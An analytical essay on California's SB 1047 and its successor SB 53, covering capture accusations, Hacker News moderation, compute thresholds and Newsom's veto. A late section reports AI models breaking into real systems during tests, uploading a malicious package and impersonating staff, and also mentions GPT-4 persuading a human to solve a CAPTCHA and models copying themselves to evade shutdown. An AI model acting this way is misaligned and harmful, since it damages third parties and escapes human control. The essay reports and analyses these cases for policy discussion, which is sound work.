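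The stronger argument is that the bill could have reduced competition indirectly, by leading Meta to stop publishing its Llama models. Startups that used them for free might then have had to buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic. That would have helped the closed labs, but mostly at the expense of Meta, which is itself a large company. The July text also included provisions that companies trying to limit competition would not have asked for. It would have required developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and required the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to widen access for researchers and startups.

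People in the AI industry had some influence on the bill, though this does not show that their employers wanted a law. Wiener told Lawfare that people working at AI labs and startup founders had first asked him to talk about AI safety, and that he then attended a series of dinners on it. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he dismissed the accusation at a town hall that technology giants had drafted the bill, noting that they "have not been cheerleading" for it. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing the text. Brookings reports that it asked for the amendment under which the state could sue only after a critical harm had occurred or become imminent. This made the bill lighter for every covered developer, including Anthropic's competitors.

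Musk's support fits the capture theory a little better. One user described the bill's backers as "also-rans like Musk" who wanted to clear away the competition just below the leaders. Musk's company xAI was linked to the campaign through Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and also advised xAI. But another user asked why Musk would care more about Llama than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did, when Llama was taking business from Musk's strongest rival. The bill would also have covered xAI's models once they were large enough. Self-interest may have played a part, but Musk's support alone doesn't prove that it did.

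### Y Combinator as opponent and owner

Y Combinator lobbied against SB 1047 while its employees moderated Hacker News, where people were arguing about the bill. In 2015 the company had made the site a separate unit with what Altman (2015), then Y Combinator's president, called "full editorial independence" in *Two HN Announcements*. The head of the site would still report to Altman but could go to Y Combinator's board of overseers instead. By 2024 Altman was running OpenAI, which also opposed the bill.

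The moderators' stated policy is to intervene less than usual when a story involves Y Combinator or a company it has funded. The moderator who posts as dang explained this in October 2024, in the thread *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*. The moderators still lowered an article critical of Y Combinator from first place to about fifteenth, but they might have lowered a similar article about another company to 55th. Dang agreed that he had a duty to protect Y Combinator's interests, but argued that the site was valuable to the company only while users trusted it, so hiding an embarrassing story would do the company more harm than good.

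Not everyone believed him. One user compared the assurance to a company investigating itself and finding nothing wrong, and another wanted a public record of every moderation decision. Without such a record, outsiders can see a story fall but usually can't tell why. Software can cause this, as around 2016, when a thread that touched on Y Combinator dropped and dang blamed the software that detects overheated discussions. In about March 2026 dang said that the software had mistakenly treated votes for a story about Y Combinator as an organised campaign, and that moderators had reversed the penalty. Moderators have also made exceptions to the policy. In early 2023 dang said they had begun to demote customer complaints about Y Combinator's startups more than before, though still less than complaints about other companies.

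The policy would have covered the June thread about Y Combinator's letter, because Y Combinator was the subject. It may not have covered the other SB 1047 threads, in which Y Combinator had only an interest.

The thread on the letter has only eight comments, but the other June thread, whose title doesn't mention Y Combinator, has even fewer. Some users may have tired of the subject after the long arguments in April. The submission may also have come at a bad hour or received too few early votes. It's also unclear whether Y Combinator would have wanted to bury the story, because the letter was part of a public campaign that needed attention.

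Most users may never have seen the thread, so its eight comments don't show a lack of interest either. Its hourly rank would show whether it ever had an audience, but only Hacker News's own records of flags and penalties could show whether someone pushed it down.

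## The compute threshold and Governor Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 selected the models it covered. The bill used the amount of computing that went into training a model and the cost of that computing. Its first duties applied before training began, when a company could estimate both figures but could not yet test the model's abilities.

The amount of computing is also a fair guide to a model's capabilities. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, calls it a useful proxy because it correlates with benchmark performance. Other governments had also adopted compute thresholds. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose a systemic risk. The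 cost condition served a different purpose, exempting any developer that spent less than $100 million on computing for a model, however many operations the money bought.

### The arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model, in July 2024, while the Assembly was considering the bill. Anyone can check whether the bill would have covered it. The usual estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this estimate to a list of open models.

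Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

Meta reports the same figure, which is 38 percent of the bill's limit of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered the model however much it cost to train. Meta could have trained a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. The users who called the bill an attack on open models were therefore talking about Llama's successors, not the version that startups could download at the time.

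### Would the bill have caught startups later?

One user in the veto thread expected better technology to make training cheaper, and compared the operations limit to declaring that 640KB of memory was all anyone would ever need "and outlawing anything more". Programs on early IBM PCs could normally use at most 640KB. Another user replied that a model had to exceed both thresholds, and that the operations limit was already above GPT-4. The reply was correct. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. The bill also attached duties to larger models rather than outlawing them.

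Another commenter objected that cost is a meaningless measure of performance because prices depend on the buyer and seller. The bill partly addressed this by using average cloud prices instead of what a company paid, so a firm could not use a discount to stay under the limit. The operation count was the rough measure of performance, while the cost condition was meant to separate developers who could afford to comply from those who might not.

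Other users feared that the bill would eventually cover startups. "Tell that to me when we get to gpt15," one wrote. That depended on two trends that commenters tended to conflate, the falling price of computing and the growing size of training runs. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, cheaper computing would have removed some models from the bill's coverage. The table starts from a price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, at which the two thresholds coincide.

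| Operations used in training | Price per 10^24 operations | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 (the size of Llama 3.1 405B) | $1 million | $38 million | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $1 million | $120 million | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $500,000 | $60 million | No |
| 6 × 10^26 | $500,000 | $300 million | Yes |

If the price halves, the bill no longer covers the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 model. But a developer that responds by training a model five times as large is covered again.

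Training runs have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, Epoch AI calculates. Yet *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. The number of operations used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

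A startup that wanted to match a 2024 model would have fallen further below the bill's threshold every year. The bill could have covered a few well-funded startups that tried to keep up with the largest labs, once they spent $100 million on computing for a single model. The state agency could not have extended the bill to cheap models, because it had no power to change the dollar figure.

No model in Epoch AI's data had passed 10^26 operations when Newsom vetoed the bill. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. A mid-2025 list includes Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26. The true number of models above the threshold in late 2026 is almost certainly higher than these three, because many developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate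 their models' compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections don't account for cost, so SB 1047 might have covered fewer.

The operation count could also miss capable models for reasons unrelated to cheaper chips. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computing power on each question after training. It recommends such thresholds only as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. SB 1047 would have required that closer look by making developers test covered models, but models below the limit would have been exempt.

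### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom (2024) made much the same criticism in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

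Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He didn't mention open-source models, perjury or companies leaving the state.

Newsom's point about small models is a better reason to add a second law than to veto the first. One Hacker News user took the veto message to mean that he wanted tougher rules for many more models, and a literal reading supports this. His complaint about basic functions was weaker, because the bill's duties fell on the developer of a covered model. A business using that model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly consisted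 of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

The demand for evidence was reasonable, but it is hard to meet for harms that have not happened yet. The bill dealt with this by letting the state agency revise the operation counts starting in 2027, but Newsom evidently wanted the analysis done first.

### Models or uses

In the veto thread, commenters kept arguing over whether the law should regulate models or the people who use them. One user wrote that running a model with nothing attached is "just making datacenters warm", and that the danger starts when someone connects it to a system that can do harm. Another added that a model a hundred times larger than any existing one would be harmless if nobody received its output, while a small, stupid one could do terrible damage if put in charge of a nuclear reactor or a healthcare system. A commenter who claimed to be a researcher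 in the field saw no risk beyond "overconfident automation", and pointed to existing rules on the criteria lenders may use to approve loans.

Other users thought the largest models were risky in themselves. One argued that as models grow, running them at all becomes the high-risk situation. Someone answered the point about unused output by saying that people who read a model's answers can act on them, and that nobody worries about a lab that throws the answers away. A supporter of the bill was amazed that investors preferred rules on use, which this user considered "vastly more intrusive" and easier for industry to capture.

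These users had different harms in mind. When someone asked what counted as a high-risk use of a language model, another user pointed to health insurers that use AI to approve or deny claims. A rule on insurance decisions would cover an insurer whose small model wrongly denied thousands of claims, which SB 1047 would not have done. But a rule on how models are used wouldn't stop a criminal from attacking a power grid with one, because the criminal is already breaking the law. Only the developer could have tested beforehand whether the model could help with such an attack.

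The supporter was right that rules on use would reach more people. A law on medical AI applies to every hospital and insurer that uses it, while SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers and large computing providers. But regulators already supervise hospitals and lenders and have some idea of what a bad decision looks like. They had no comparable experience with frontier models. California could also regulate both. Newsom noted in his message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

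### Did investors cause the veto?

Some users didn't believe Newsom's explanation. "He's dissembling," one wrote, arguing that Newsom vetoed the bill because venture capitalists had rallied against it, and that he would have been even more likely to veto a broader one. Another predicted that Newsom would run for president in four years and want donations from AI companies.

Investors had certainly campaigned against the bill, and the Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But neither commenter offered a record of a meeting, a donation or a private message that would show whether Newsom gave in to the campaign or agreed with it.

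Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025 is better evidence of his reasons for the veto. That bill, also by Wiener, relied on a training-compute threshold too and put its heaviest duties on rich companies. Unless Newsom had changed his mind, his objection to covering only the largest models therefore can't have been decisive. The bills differed more in how much they demanded of developers. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes the veto as a finding that SB 1047 was too burdensome, which is blunter than anything in the veto message.

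This fits the theory that investors persuaded Newsom, since they disliked the same burdens, but it fits equally well with him reaching that view on his own. A user in a September 2025 Hacker News thread, *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, wrote that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were "vigorously opposing" that bill too. If so, Newsom signed SB 53 over their objections, which is some evidence against the theory. The investors' campaign probably made a veto easier, but nothing here shows that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 without it.

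### How could a model do that much damage?

Several users in the veto thread could not see how a model would cause a disaster on the scale the bill described. One asked how it could "possibly hack something" and do $500 million of damage. Supporters replied that the bill was about future models. One compared two reasoning systems from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, to GPT-1, and expected their equivalent of GPT-4 to be "a scary technology to let roam the internet".

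A sceptic blamed bad reporting for the idea that models might break out. Before GPT-4's release, testers had got it to persuade a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The sceptic pointed out that the testers had put GPT-4 inside a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The sceptic concluded that the model never really had the ability. But the program was a simple loop, and by 2026 companies routinely sold models as agents that run in such loops.

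Another sceptic mocked the idea that a system could not be turned off, since electrical codes require disconnects almost everywhere. Others answered that a model might run on computers across the world, or copy itself before anyone noticed a problem. A switch is enough to shut down a company's own data centre, but it would not stop copies on other people's machines, and the bill's shutdown duty would not have covered those copies either.

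In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a milder case from October 2026, in which agents in another company's test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff without reaching private data.

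The break-ins weaken the argument that harm requires someone to deliberately connect a model to a dangerous system. Here the connection was accidental, and the models carried out the break-ins themselves. The break-ins also happened during testing, so a law that applied only to hospitals, banks and other users would not have covered them. Still, the commenters who worried about connections had a point, because a properly isolated test would have prevented the break-ins regardless of what the models could do.

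None of this amounts to a critical harm as the bill defined it, and SB 1047 might not even have required a report. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the final text, lists a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" as one kind of reportable incident. The testers had asked for hacking, though not of real companies, and a report was due only if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The incidents show that a model can break into real systems, but not whether it could bring down a power grid.

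### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier AI, and SB 53 drew on its recommendations. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It kept SB 1047's focus on regulating developers of the most powerful models but required much less of them.

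| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; large computing providers; auditors | Developers of models above a compute threshold, with a separate class for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
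| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Generally within 15 days, faster in the gravest cases |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Fines as a share of computing cost | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection and plans for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The law firm ZwillGen also lists pre-training safety procedures among the requirements that SB 53 left out. Skadden notes that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In the 2024 veto thread, one user dismissed audits as a purely retrospective tool that "cannot prove anything". Another replied that an auditor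 could check whether a company's release process included particular safety tests. Under SB 53, outsiders can read a company's plan, but the law does not require an independent audit of whether the company follows it.

The revenue test addresses some of the fear about startups, because a young company could raise enough money to train a huge model without counting as a large developer until its sales grew. Because more companies may cross the compute threshold over time, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

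Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, and most Hacker News users who commented on the endorsement were hostile. The site frontpage preserves the thread, with usernames, as it stood about six hours after it opened. In that version, at least nine users accused Anthropic of using regulation to hold back competitors, and five of them called it "regulatory capture". The most specific accusation was that the bill "just happens to match what they're already doing". Some of the anger was about Anthropic's work for the Pentagon and had little to do with SB 53.

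Defenders were fewer. One asked whether companies should oppose all regulation to prove their good faith. A critic replied that a regulation is probably good if a company throws a tantrum about it, and may be meant to stifle competition if the company cheers. By that rule of thumb, the opposition of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz would count in SB 53's favour. Another defender doubted that compliance would be what kept newcomers out, since they already needed so much data and computing.

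The complaint that SB 53 matched Anthropic's existing practice was fair, since publishing a safety plan is little extra work for a company that already has one. But the burden on a rival would also be modest, and the revenue threshold exempted smaller rivals from the duties for large developers. Another user feared that incident reports would mean sending logs of users' conversations to the state. Someone replied that neither a report on a serious incident nor a summary of a risk assessment is a user log.
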